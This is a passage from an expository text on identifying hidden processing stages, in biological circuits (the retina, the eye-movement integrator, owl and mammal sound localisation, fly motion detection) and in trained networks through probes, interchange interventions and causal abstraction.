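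Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, made fewer assumptions. They fitted a three-layer network to the responses of ganglion cells in retinas shown jittering photographs, with eight types of unit in each of the first two layers. They then compared these units with 43 bipolar and amacrine cells from other retinas. On average, a real cell's best match in the model was about as good as its best match among the other real cells. They compared single units with single cells, not weighted combinations, so a T that thoroughly mixed the units would have made the matches worse. The layers correspond less neatly, because some amacrine cells matched units in the first layer, where one might expect only bipolar cells.

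The stimuli used for fitting affected what these models could reproduce. When a regular series of flashes skips one, some ganglion cells fire a burst at the moment of the missing flash. Models fitted to photographs reproduced this burst, but models fitted to random checkerboards did not. Only models fitted to films of swimming fish were sensitive to an object moving against its background.

Bagherian and colleagues found almost the opposite in simulation. They needed about 400 random checkerboards to recover a circuit well, compared with about 630 photographs. This is probably because their model class contained the true circuit, so the best stimuli were those that exercised every connection efficiently. Models of a real retina are never exactly right, so they have to be fitted to the conditions that matter, as *Nonlinear System Identification* advises.

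### Artificial networks in place of the brain

In most of the brain, researchers know much less about the wiring and can't easily check a model's internal units. Vision researchers often rank artificial networks by how well their activations predict recordings from monkeys' visual areas, but very different networks get nearly the same scores. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with artificial networks to test whether this method would identify the right network if it were among the candidates.

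The researchers used six architectures, or designs for how a network's units connect. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. CORnet-S also has recurrent connections, which feed signals back into earlier steps. A transformer combines information from different patches of an image using a mechanism called attention, and MLP-Mixer combines patches in a fixed way. Each architecture was used in turn as the target. The researchers sampled 3,000 units from each of its layers, as if recording from neurons, and compared these units' responses to 3,200 images with those of all six candidates. The correct candidate had the same architecture and training images as the target but different random starting weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where it was an exact copy.

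One comparison used linear regression to predict each unit in a target network as a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of a candidate network. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual responses on images left out of the fitting. The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. CORnet-S was the best match for some layers of ResNet18, so a researcher who trusted that result would wrongly conclude that the target had recurrent connections.

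The other comparison, centred kernel alignment, measures how similarly a network responds to each pair of images, then checks whether the target and the candidate have the same pattern of similarities. The correct architecture scored highest every time, although some wrong ones came close. It led by a clear margin when Han and colleagues included every unit instead of 3,000. Single-neuron recordings are noisy and usually cover only a few hundred neurons.

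These conditions were favourable because the candidates included the target's own design, whereas no candidate will match a brain exactly. Han and colleagues then ran a more realistic test that excluded the target's design and asked only whether the target used convolution or attention. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers. The two families' kernel alignment scores did not differ significantly for seven layers of a convolutional target and seven layers of a transformer target. Regression scores may also be near their useful limit, because AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet.

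All of this concerns wiring, but a network can be wired differently from a brain area and still represent the same things. Two architectures trained on the same images may compute similar quantities by different means, and should then get similar scores. Regression and kernel alignment also aren't designed to identify individual units. Regression can undo almost any linear mixing of a candidate network's units, and kernel alignment ignores rotations of them. To test wiring, Han and colleagues suggest choosing stimuli for which particular hypotheses predict different responses. For example, distant parts of an image should interact in a densely connected layer but not in one with only local connections.

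### A simulated zebrafish with known wiring

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, ran a similar test on a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns to follow moving stripes. They modelled 36 units in its visual circuit. An early group of 8 receives motion signals from the eyes, a later group of 24 combines the signals from both eyes, and 4 more control swimming and turning. They could record every unit without noise. They used a language model to write and revise thousands of lines of candidate code, and kept programs that predicted the activity well. The training data covered three patterns of motion, and they tested generalisation on a fourth.

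The table compares the best model from each of two runs of the search, one without information about the wiring and one with it. Activity ranges from 0 to 1. The last row shows how far each unit's influence on the others differs from its influence in the true circuit.

| Error | Without wiring | With wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, familiar motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction, new motion | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
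| Influence between units | 8.33 | 0.26 |

The model without wiring was almost perfect on new recordings of familiar motion, but its error was about 2,800 times larger on the new pattern. In the true circuit, the early group drives the later group, whose members don't connect to one another. The model instead predicted the later group's activity largely from that group's own past activity, which worked only while the stimuli were familiar.

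That model was unusually bad. Among the 50 best models from the same search, the median error on new motion was 0.0083, compared with 0.0003 for the 50 best models with wiring. But their median error on influence was still 7.58, compared with 0.34 for the models with wiring. Good generalisation is therefore a better sign of the right mechanism than accuracy on familiar stimuli, but a model with the wrong mechanism can still generalise fairly well.

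The wiring information specified the order of the groups and which connections exist, but not their strengths or whether they excite or inhibit. The second search therefore did not have to discover which connections were missing within the later group. It did discover the signs and relative strengths of the connections from the early group to the later one, and these closely matched the true circuit.

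When Lueckmann and colleagues withheld sensory input from a model built on the true circuit, it predicted worse than a simple average of recent activity. Without input, the circuit's activity dies away, whereas the average predicts continued activity. When they restored the input, the model's error fell to the limit of numerical precision. In a living fish, smells, sounds and touch may also drive the neurons, so an experimenter who doesn't record them could reject the right model for the same reason.

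## Predicted stages in three biological circuits

Researchers have sometimes predicted a processing stage in a nervous system years before anyone could record from the neurons that might carry it out. Three of these predictions concern eye movements, hearing and motion detection. In each case, researchers reasoned from the circuit's inputs and outputs, and later experiments gave them access to the neurons in between.

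### Why the eyes need an integrator

When people turn their heads while reading a sign, their eyes turn the other way at about the same speed, which keeps the sign clear. The input to this reflex comes from the semicircular canals of the inner ear, whose nerve fibres signal how fast the head is turning. The output comes from motor neurons, which make the eye muscles contract.

David Robinson, an engineer who studied eye movements, began with the muscles. A historical note, *Two Electrical Engineers, One Problem, and Evolution Produced the Same Solution*, describes how he measured their tension during saccades, the rapid jumps that eyes make about three times a second. A short spell of high tension moves the eye, and a steady tension then holds it in place, since elastic tissue would otherwise pull it back towards the centre. A motor neuron's firing rate R therefore depends on both the eye's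 position E and its velocity dE/dt:

R = R₀ + kE + r × dE/dt

Here R₀ is the firing rate when the eye is still and looking straight ahead, and k and r are constants that differ between neurons. Robinson explains in *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements* that researchers can write such an equation for the eye, but not for an arm, because opposing eye muscles never contract together and the load on them never changes.

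Suppose R₀ is 100 spikes per second, k is 5 and r is 0.8, all made-up values. The head turns left at 10 degrees per second for two seconds and stops, so the eyes have to turn 20 degrees to the right and stay there. Just before the head stops, the motor neuron should fire at 100 + 5 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 208 spikes per second, and just afterwards at 200. But by then the canals are signalling zero velocity, as they did before the head moved, so their current signal doesn't indicate that the eyes should be 20 degrees to the right.

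Something between the canals and the motor neurons must therefore add up velocity over time, an operation that mathematicians call integration. If v is the velocity command, the missing quantity is

E(t) = E(0) + ∫ v dt

Robinson called this stage the neural integrator. Saccades and the smooth tracking of moving objects also begin as velocity commands, so they need the integrator too. The argument depends on the force that pulls the eye back. Without that force, k would be zero, and the eye itself would turn a velocity command into a position. According to the historical note, most modellers adopted the integrator before there was any physiological evidence for it.

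### Removing the integrator

The equation also predicts what happens if the integrator fails and the motor neurons receive only the velocity command. In the example, a steady command of 10 degrees per second adds 8 spikes per second, which is enough to hold the eye at 8 / 5 = 1.6 degrees. The eye should therefore shift slightly and stop instead of continuing to turn. After a saccade, the firing rate should fall back to R₀, which leaves r × dE/dt = −kE. The eye should then drift back to the centre with a time constant of r / k = 0.16 seconds. In that time, its distance from the centre falls to about 37% of its starting value, for example from 20 degrees to about 7 degrees.

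Chéron and Godaux (1987) tested these predictions in cats, for which the theory also gives a drift time constant of 0.16 seconds. They injected kainic acid, which kills neurons but spares nerve fibres passing through, into the nucleus prepositus hypoglossi and the neighbouring medial vestibular nucleus in the brainstem. The eyes then drifted after each saccade with a time constant sometimes as low as 0.2 seconds. The theory also predicted that when the cats were rotated slowly back and forth, their eye movements would run 93 degrees ahead of normal, about a quarter of a cycle, because eye position would follow head velocity. After injections into the prepositus, they ran 69 to 98 degrees ahead. Injecting harmless fluid there had no effect, and kainic acid in the nearby reticular formation caused no drift.

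Cannon and Robinson (1987) got similar results in monkeys. *The Neural Integrators of the Mammalian Saccadic System* (Moschovakis, 1997) gives the drift's time constant as low as 200 milliseconds. A sudden change in the velocity of the head or the visual scene now produced a sudden change in eye position, as the equation predicts. This result is more informative than a general loss of control would have been, because the eyes could still move and the velocity command still reached them, but the conversion to position was missing.

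The monkeys' vertical gaze was much less impaired, with a time constant of 2.5 seconds. Vertical integration depends mainly on a different structure, the interstitial nucleus of Cajal. Silencing it on one side left monkeys unable to hold their eyes up or down, but they could still hold them to the left or right. The two lesions nearly form a double dissociation, but they separate horizontal from vertical movement rather than two steps in one computation.

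Researchers have also disagreed about whether saccades and the head-turning reflex share an integrator. An analysis of monkeys with prepositus lesions concluded that they don't, because the damage seemed to shorten the time constant for holding gaze but not the one for the reflex. *Linear regression of eye velocity on eye position and head velocity* (2002) reanalysed the data and found that the earlier method had hidden most of the damage to the reflex by ignoring the saccades that keep resetting the eyes during head rotation. With a better method, both time constants fell together after each lesion, as expected if there is one integrator.

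### Holding a signal for 20 seconds

A single neuron can't store an eye position for long. Anastasio, Barreiro and Bronski (2017), in *A geometric method for eigenvalue problems with low-rank perturbations*, put the time constant of one neuron at about 5 milliseconds and that of the integrator at about 20 seconds, some 4,000 times longer. The usual explanation is positive feedback, in which neurons keep one another active after the input stops. In the simplest version, a neuron with activity x and time constant τ gets back a fraction λ of its own output:

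τ × dx/dt = −x + λx + input

Once the input stops, the activity decays with a time constant of τ / (1 − λ). If τ is 5 milliseconds, a time constant of 20 seconds requires λ = 0.99975. With λ at 0.99, the time constant is half a second, and with λ above 1 the activity grows without limit. The same formula holds for the most persistent pattern of activity in a linear network of such neurons. There, λ is the factor by which the connections multiply that pattern, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connection strengths.

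Biological connections are unlikely to be that precise. Shaikh (2019), in *Human Gaze Holding and Its Disorders*, describes the brainstem network as inherently leaky, with feedback through the cerebellum compensating. When patients with cerebellar damage look to one side, their eyes drift back towards the centre and then jump out again. Moschovakis reports that destroying the cerebellum in animals cut the time constant to about 1.3 seconds, but notes that such drastic surgery has side effects and that researchers disagree about the cerebellum's role. If it does contribute, the integrator has no sharp anatomical boundary.

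How the two sides of the brain cooperate is also unclear. In Chéron and Godaux's cats, a single injection impaired gaze holding in both directions. According to *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, fish with one side silenced could still hold their eyes steady over half of the normal range. So, at least in fish, one half of the circuit can store a position without the other.

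### Robinson's case against his own diagrams

In a block diagram, the integrator is a box that takes in velocity and puts out position. By 1991, Robinson thought such diagrams were valuable for diagnosing disorders but useless, and even misleading, for predicting what an electrode would record from the integrator's neurons.

His first example concerned the place in the brainstem where velocity commands for the head-turning reflex, for saccades and for smooth tracking converge. A block diagram needs only three lines that meet at the motor neurons. But recordings from cells just before the motor neurons fit a different description:

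R = R₀ + a × reflex velocity + b × saccade velocity + c × tracking velocity

The coefficients a, b and c varied from cell to cell, apparently at random. Anastasio and Robinson trained a small artificial network, starting from random weights, to combine the three commands, and its hidden units carried the same kind of mixture. The network spread the signals over many units and reassembled them in the right proportions at the output. Neuroscientists have since found similar mixtures in the cortex and call them mixed selectivity.

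A second network learned to turn the eyes in response to head rotations in the vertical planes. Mathematically, this task is a change of coordinates from the axes of the canals to the axes of the muscles. In a block diagram, each intermediate neuron's preferred axis would lie somewhere between the two. The preferred axes of the hidden units instead pointed in many directions, as did those of neurons that other researchers recorded in cats. Robinson concluded that it may be meaningless to ask which coordinate system such a neuron uses.

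The integrator itself raised a further problem. Let T stand for r / k, and let m be the command to the eye muscles, scaled so that holding the eye at 20 degrees takes a command of 20. Robinson's diagram computes m by adding T × v to the output of an integrator. Galiana and Outerbridge proposed a different one, which has no integrator. It contains a copy of the eye's own sluggish mechanics, whose output c feeds back into the command:

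m = T × v + c

Since the copy responds to commands just as the eye does, it obeys T × dc/dt + c = m. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dc/dt = v, so c is the integral of velocity. The circuits in the two diagrams send identical commands to the eye, so this is another case where input-output measurements can't distinguish different feedback arrangements. Arnold and Robinson trained a network on this task, and it developed both feedforward and feedback connections. All its hidden units carried velocity and position in varying proportions. Robinson suspected that the question of which diagram was correct had no answer.

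He went further in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992), where he wrote that hidden units contain "bits and scraps of signals". He argued that explaining any real neural network cell by cell was futile, and that researchers might have to settle for understanding the brain at higher levels of organization.

Later recordings suggest that he was too pessimistic about what the mixtures could reveal. Joshua, Medina and Lisberger (2013), in *Diversity of Neural Responses in the Brainstem during Smooth Pursuit Eye Movements*, recorded from monkeys tracking a moving spot and measured how much each neuron's firing depended on the eye's acceleration, velocity and position. Neurons that receive direct input from the cerebellum responded mostly to acceleration and velocity, and peaked 278 milliseconds after the spot began to move. Motor neurons responded mainly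 to position and peaked at 692 milliseconds. Other neurons in the vestibular nucleus responded to a wide range of blends of the three, many of them intermediate between those two groups, as if each neuron had received a partly integrated signal.

Joshua and colleagues then used the mixtures to choose between possible circuits. They simulated 18 units with time constants of 5 milliseconds, connected in a sequence with strong forward connections and mostly weak backward ones. This circuit integrated the input and reproduced the variety of responses. A circuit with random connections also integrated, but all its units responded alike. When forward and backward connections were equally strong, much of the variety disappeared. The researchers could therefore reject some circuits that produced the right output, but other circuits worked as well as their own, including one whose neurons had different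 time constants.

Robinson's original prediction holds only for the operation. The brainstem integrates velocity to get position, and damage there abolishes the conversion in the way his equation predicts. But the circuit doesn't keep velocity and position signals separate, and the integrator has no clear input stage. The neurons that pass the cerebellum's signals to the integrator also carry a position signal that the cerebellum doesn't supply, so they must be receiving feedback from the integrator.

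### Delay lines in the owl

A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, by at most about 0.7 milliseconds in humans. In 1948, the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could turn this time difference into a direction. In his circuit, nerve fibres from the two ears run towards each other along a row of neurons. Signals take time to travel, so a neuron near the left end of the row receives the left ear's signal early and the right ear's signal late. Each neuron is a coincidence detector, firing most when signals from both ears arrive together.

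Suppose there are five neurons and a signal takes 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel from one to the next. A sound reaches the left ear at time zero and the right ear 100 microseconds later.

| Neuron | Left ear's signal arrives (microseconds) | Right ear's signal arrives (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 300 |
| 2 | 50 | 250 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 150 | 150 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 |

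Neuron 4 fires most. A sound from straight ahead would activate neuron 3 most, so the position of the most active neuron indicates where the sound comes from. The proposal has three parts: fibres that act as delay lines, coincidence detectors, and a map in which each position stands for a direction.

Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found all three in barn owls in the late 1980s. Fibres from the two ears enter the nucleus laminaris, a brainstem structure, from opposite sides. Signals take longer to reach neurons further along each fibre, and each neuron responds best to the time difference between the ears that these delays cancel.

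Takahashi, Moiseff and Konishi showed in 1984 that the owl processes time and loudness differences separately. They recorded from neurons further along the pathway that respond only to sounds from a particular direction. Anaesthetising the nucleus magnocellularis, which supplies the nucleus laminaris, altered these neurons' responses to time differences but not to loudness differences. Anaesthetising the nucleus angularis did the reverse. This double dissociation supports two separate pathways, while the evidence for delay lines in the time pathway comes from the recordings.

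### A different code in small mammals

In 2001, David McAlpine and colleagues recorded from guinea pigs and found a pattern that doesn't fit Jeffress's map, although many researchers had for years expected mammals to have the same circuit as owls. A neuron's preferred time difference depended on the pitch it was tuned to, and was typically around an eighth of a cycle. For a 500-hertz tone, one cycle lasts 2,000 microseconds, so the preferred difference is about 250 microseconds, which is more than a guinea pig's small head can produce.

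A map of preferred directions would not work if many of the neurons responded most strongly to directions from which no sound can come. But the response curves of these neurons are steepest near straight ahead, so a small movement of the source there changes their firing rates a lot. Most neurons on the left side of the brain respond most strongly to sounds from the right, and vice versa, so the brain could find the direction by comparing the total activity on the two sides, without a row of neurons for different directions.

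The source of the delays may differ too. When Antje Brand and colleagues (2002) blocked inhibition in the gerbil's medial superior olive, where signals from the two ears first meet, the neurons' preferred time differences moved towards zero. This suggested that precisely timed inhibition creates the delay, rather than the length of the fibres. Tom Franken and colleagues (2015) recorded from inside these neurons and concluded instead that the delay arises from how the cell's electrical properties interact with the signals it has just received. On that account, delaying and comparing the signals are a single step.

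The difference between owls and small mammals may come from head size and sound frequency. Nicol Harper and McAlpine calculated in 2004 that these determine which code is more accurate. With a small head and low frequencies, two broad populations of neurons do best, while a larger head or higher frequencies favour neurons with many different preferred delays. Barn owls have modest heads but use unusually high frequencies for timing. Both kinds of animal have to extract the time difference, and both do so by comparing when signals arrive from the two ears. The prediction of delay lines and a map was correct for the owl, but the task doesn't require them.

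### Predicting a motion detector from a beetle

A photoreceptor in an insect's eye responds to a passing bar in the same way whether the bar moves left or right. A later neuron can detect direction only by comparing signals from different places at different times. In the 1950s, Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt worked out a possible form of this comparison from behaviour alone, by measuring how a beetle walking on a spherical maze tended to turn when it saw moving patterns (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019, *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*).

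Their model takes signals A and B from two neighbouring points in the eye. It delays A and multiplies it by B, does the same with the roles reversed, and subtracts:

output = A(t − τ) × B(t) − A(t) × B(t − τ)

The fixed delay τ simplifies the original model, which uses a filter that smears the signal over time. If a spot passes A and reaches B after a time τ, the delayed signal from A coincides with the signal from B, so the first product is 1, the second is 0, and the output is +1. Movement the other way gives −1. The model must multiply the signals because if it added them, each spot would contribute the same total in either direction, and only the timing would differ.

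The model also predicts a motion illusion. Brightening counts as +1 and darkening as −1, so if A brightens and B then darkens, the first product is −1 and the model signals movement in the wrong direction. People see this illusion when a moving pattern swaps black and white at every other frame, and motion-sensitive neurons in flies also signal the wrong direction for some versions of the pattern.

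### The cells that compute direction

Finding the detector in a fly took more than half a century. Researchers could record from the large tangential cells, which respond as the model's output should, with excitation for one direction and inhibition for the other. But each of these cells covers a large part of the visual field, so the local comparisons must happen earlier, in cells too small for the electrodes of the time. Genetic tools for the fruit fly eventually let researchers make chosen cell types light up when active, or block their output.

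The comparison takes place in two cell types, T4 and T5. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each type has four subtypes, one for each direction of motion (up, down, forwards and backwards). According to *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior*, their input neurons are not selective for direction. Borst and colleagues report that blocking both types abolished the tangential cells' responses to motion and the turns flies make to follow a moving scene. In another double dissociation, blocking T4 alone removed responses to bright edges, and blocking T5 alone removed responses to dark ones.

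The fly's circuit also performs the model's subtraction, in a slightly different form. T4 and T5 cells excite the tangential cells directly. They also excite intermediate neurons, which inhibit the tangential cells that prefer the opposite direction. When researchers activated T4 and T5 cells with light, the tangential cells were quickly excited and then inhibited after a delay, as this wiring would produce.

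### Where the fly departs from the model

In the original model, a single detector handles both brightening and darkening, so multiplying a positive signal by a negative one produces the illusion of reversed motion. The fly separates brightening and darkening into two pathways before it computes direction. Simulations showed that these pathways can produce the illusion without interacting, provided the input neurons keep responding a little after a change in brightness. Researchers had previously taken the illusion as evidence that the pathways interact. Later recordings showed that T4 and T5 cells do respond to some combinations of brightening and darkening, but not as the model's multiplication predicts, so the model's explanation was wrong even though it predicted the behaviour correctly.

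The first comparison also involves more than a single multiplication. Barlow and Levick had proposed a different mechanism for the rabbit's retina, in which a delayed signal from one neighbour blocks the response to movement opposite to the preferred direction. *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* found both mechanisms in T4 cells. Signals from one side strengthen the response to movement in the preferred direction, and signals from the other side suppress the response to movement in the opposite direction. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* found the same arrangement in every subtype of T4 and T5.

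This helps explain why T4 and T5 cells are already highly selective. In Hassenstein and Reichardt's model, both products are substantial for motion in either direction, and only the subtraction makes the output selective. If the products were 10 and 9, the difference would be 1, and small random errors in the products could exceed it. Suppressing responses to the wrong direction first makes the subtraction more reliable.

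The model also does not specify how a neuron could multiply. *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* lists five models that correlate signals from neighbouring points and notes that, with one exception, nobody had explained how neurons carry out the multiplication. Lukas Groschner and colleagues gave an explanation for T4 in 2022. Excitation arrives just as an inhibitory input switches off, and the cell's response to the two events together is larger than the sum of its responses to each alone, so the cell can behave much like a multiplier.

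### A right stage and a right implementation

We can predict a stage most confidently when every system with the same inputs and outputs must have it. Once the head stops, the semicircular canals no longer signal that it has turned, so any system that holds the eyes in their new position must have stored some information. A single photoreceptor responds the same way to motion in either direction, so any system that distinguishes the two directions must compare signals across space and time. These conclusions apply to neurons, artificial networks and mechanical devices because they depend only on the available information and the required output.

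No such argument shows that a circuit needs delay lines, a map of directions or a separate cell for position, because other circuits can do the same work without them. To test those proposals, researchers had to measure delays along the owl's nerve fibres, block inhibition in the gerbil and record from T4 cells. Robinson's lesions could confirm that integration takes place in the brainstem, but could not show how the neurons divide the work. All three circuits also lie close to sense organs or muscles, where researchers know what the inputs and outputs mean. Researchers often don't know this deep inside a brain or a large trained network, which makes it much harder to argue that a particular stage is necessary.

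## Testing whether a network computes a hypothesised variable

An investigator can test a proposed stage more directly in a trained network than in a brainstem, because they can read and overwrite every activation. Suppose they suspect that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, by first computing S = a + b. They can check whether the activations contain S, then change S and see whether the output changes as expected.

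### Reading a variable with a probe

To train a probe for S, the investigator runs the network on many inputs, records the activations of one layer, and labels each recording with the true value of a + b. A linear probe predicts S from the activations h₁, h₂ and so on with a weighted sum:

predicted S = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + constant

The investigator then scores the trained probe on new inputs and ideally compares it with a probe trained on a network with random weights, as in the study of depth in Stable Diffusion.

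A good score is limited evidence that the network computes S, because the probe may be doing the computation itself. If the layer merely passes on a and b, a linear probe can add them and predict S perfectly, even though the network hasn't added them yet. More complex probes can compute even more. Researchers have tried to control for this, for example by allowing for how much a probe could memorise. But as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they never settled how to trade off a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

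A network may also contain a quantity that it never uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. A probe could read gender perfectly from this neuron, but removing the neuron would not change the model's behaviour.

Probes can read a variable from a network's activity even when there is little evidence that the network uses it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes to read carries while the language model Olmo-3-7B added long numbers. The probes worked about equally well at every layer. Dalton then replaced part of the model's activity with activity from a matched problem that had the opposite carry, choosing problems where this should change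 exactly one digit. On 64 new pairs, an early version of the model gave the predicted answer once and the final version gave it eight times. The model may still use carries, since the experiment may have replaced the wrong activity, but the evidence that it does is much weaker than the probes alone would suggest.

### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Dalton's test was an interchange intervention, which needs two inputs, a base and a source. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base, so S is 1 + 2 = 3 and the output is 3 + 3 = 6, and (4, 5, 6) as the source, so S is 4 + 5 = 9 and the output is 9 + 6 = 15. The investigator runs the network on the source and saves the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold S, then runs it on the base, overwrites those neurons with the saved activations, and lets the network finish. If the neurons hold S and the rest of the network uses it, the output should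 be 9 + 3 = 12. If they hold nothing relevant, the output will stay at 6, and if they hold the final total, it will be 15.

An output of 12 doesn't show that the neurons hold a + b, however, because the output would also be 12 if they held b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (2 + 10). Each number in the source is three more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them adds six. A source of (2, 7, 6) separates the hypotheses, because the output would be 12 if the neurons held a + b, 14 if they held b + c, and 10 if they held a + c. Investigators therefore need many pairs of base and source, including some for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs.

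Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of input pairs for which the network and the hypothesised algorithm give the same output after the same swap. A score of 50% could be chance on a yes-or-no task, but would be impressive on a task with a thousand possible answers.

The score also depends on which variable the investigator swaps. In one task, GPT-2 has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that swapping the components that write the name into the output gave the predicted answer for 99.5% of pairs. A high score is expected here, because this swap largely transfers the answer itself. Swapping earlier components, which steer the model away from the repeated name, succeeded for 64.5% of pairs, compared with 1% for randomly chosen components. The 64.5% result is better evidence about the intermediate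 steps.

An intermediate average success rate might mean that the hypothesis holds for some inputs and fails for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for this by linking two inputs whenever the swap works in both directions, then searching for groups of inputs that are nearly all linked to one another. Any cut-off for success is also somewhat arbitrary. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) counts how many units of a recurrent network a swap must include to succeed at least 90% of the time. In one network, this number fell from four to three between two points in training, although task accuracy barely changed.

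### Causal abstraction

In the theory behind these tests, an algorithm is a directed graph. In the example, arrows run from a and b to S, and from S and c to the output Y. Each variable has a rule for computing its value from the variables that point to it. Intervening on S means replacing its rule with a chosen value and recomputing everything downstream. A network is also a directed graph, with a node for every neuron, so an investigator can intervene on its neurons in the same way.

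Connecting the two graphs takes a pair of maps. One, τ, translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. If i overwrites the neurons for S with their activations from the source (4, 5, 6), then ω(i) sets S to 9, and both routes should give Y = 12 for the base (1, 2, 3). Interchange intervention accuracy checks this match only for the output and only for a sample of swaps.

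*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires the investigator to sort the neurons into separate groups, one for each variable and one for the remaining neurons, so that each variable's value depends only on its own group.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example. A network takes two pairs of objects as input and must output whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. For the first pair, with values x₁ and x₂, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both neurons are at zero if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. Together the neurons represent the variable "same or different",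 and τ discards the size of the difference.

### Variables spread over many neurons

Trained networks rarely keep each intermediate variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger and his co-workers had earlier trained a network on this task and found no group of neurons that matched the intermediate variables. They found a match after rotating the activations, that is, describing the same state along a different set of perpendicular axes.

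A made-up two-neuron network shows how a rotation can help. Neuron 1 holds 0.8S − 0.6c and neuron 2 holds 0.6S + 0.8c. The output is 0.2 times neuron 1 plus 1.4 times neuron 2, which equals S + c.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | S | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 0.6 | 4.2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 3.6 | 10.2 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Base with neuron 1 swapped | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
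| Base with neuron 2 swapped | 0.6 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| Base with S swapped | 5.4 | 7.8 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Swapping either neuron changes both S and c, so neither swap gives 12. The investigator has to rotate to the axes for S and c, swap the first coordinate and rotate back. If R is the rotation, the new activations are

h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D) R h_base + D R h_source]

where D keeps the coordinates assigned to S and sets the rest to zero, and I − D does the reverse.

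In a real network nobody knows R beforehand, so distributed alignment search learns it. The investigator picks a layer, decides how many coordinates S may occupy, and uses the algorithm to work out the correct output for a large set of swaps. Training then adjusts R to make the network more likely to give those outputs, while the network's weights stay fixed. Because training fits R to these swaps, only the score on new pairs counts as evidence.

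A swap can also put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. For example, the natural states of two neurons might fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If one input gives the state (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second input gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common types of intervention push activations away from their natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But an unnatural state may activate connections that ordinary inputs leave inactive, and the network could then give the predicted output for the wrong reason. Adding a penalty for unnatural states to the alignment search reduced the problem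 in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

### A map that can match any algorithm

A rotation is a modest kind of map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit investigators to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the map may be any invertible function, however complicated, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

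- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information is lost.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

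Sutter, Minder and colleagues argue that most networks of interest roughly satisfy these conditions, though they acknowledge exceptions. The theorem holds because each layer still contains all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can rearrange that information so that some coordinates hold S and the others hold the rest. After a swap, the coordinates together determine the algorithm's answer, and the inverse map can convert them into activations that make the network produce that answer. The match with S = a + b would be perfect even if the network actually computed b + c first.

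To test whether such maps can be found in practice, they used small invertible neural networks as the maps. On the task of comparing two pairs, rotations had scored much worse in a trained network's third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the intermediate variables became hard to manipulate there. A nonlinear map scored close to perfectly in every layer. The most complicated map also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

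The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the right name. Their hypothesised variable recorded the order in which the two names appeared. With random weights, models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Rotations came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed its performance on the task.

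A model with random weights can't complete these sentences, so the map must have supplied the missing computation. Powerful probes have the same problem. An interchange intervention at least changes the output, but the change may come from what the map has learned about the network rather than from a variable the network computes.

### Restricting the map

One option is to allow only rotations or other linear maps when looking for the variable in a layer's activations. Geiger and colleagues justify this restriction by arguing that if a simple linear operation can extract a quantity from a layer, later layers can probably extract it too. But a linear map could miss a variable that a network stores nonlinearly, as some small recurrent networks do when they repeat a sequence.

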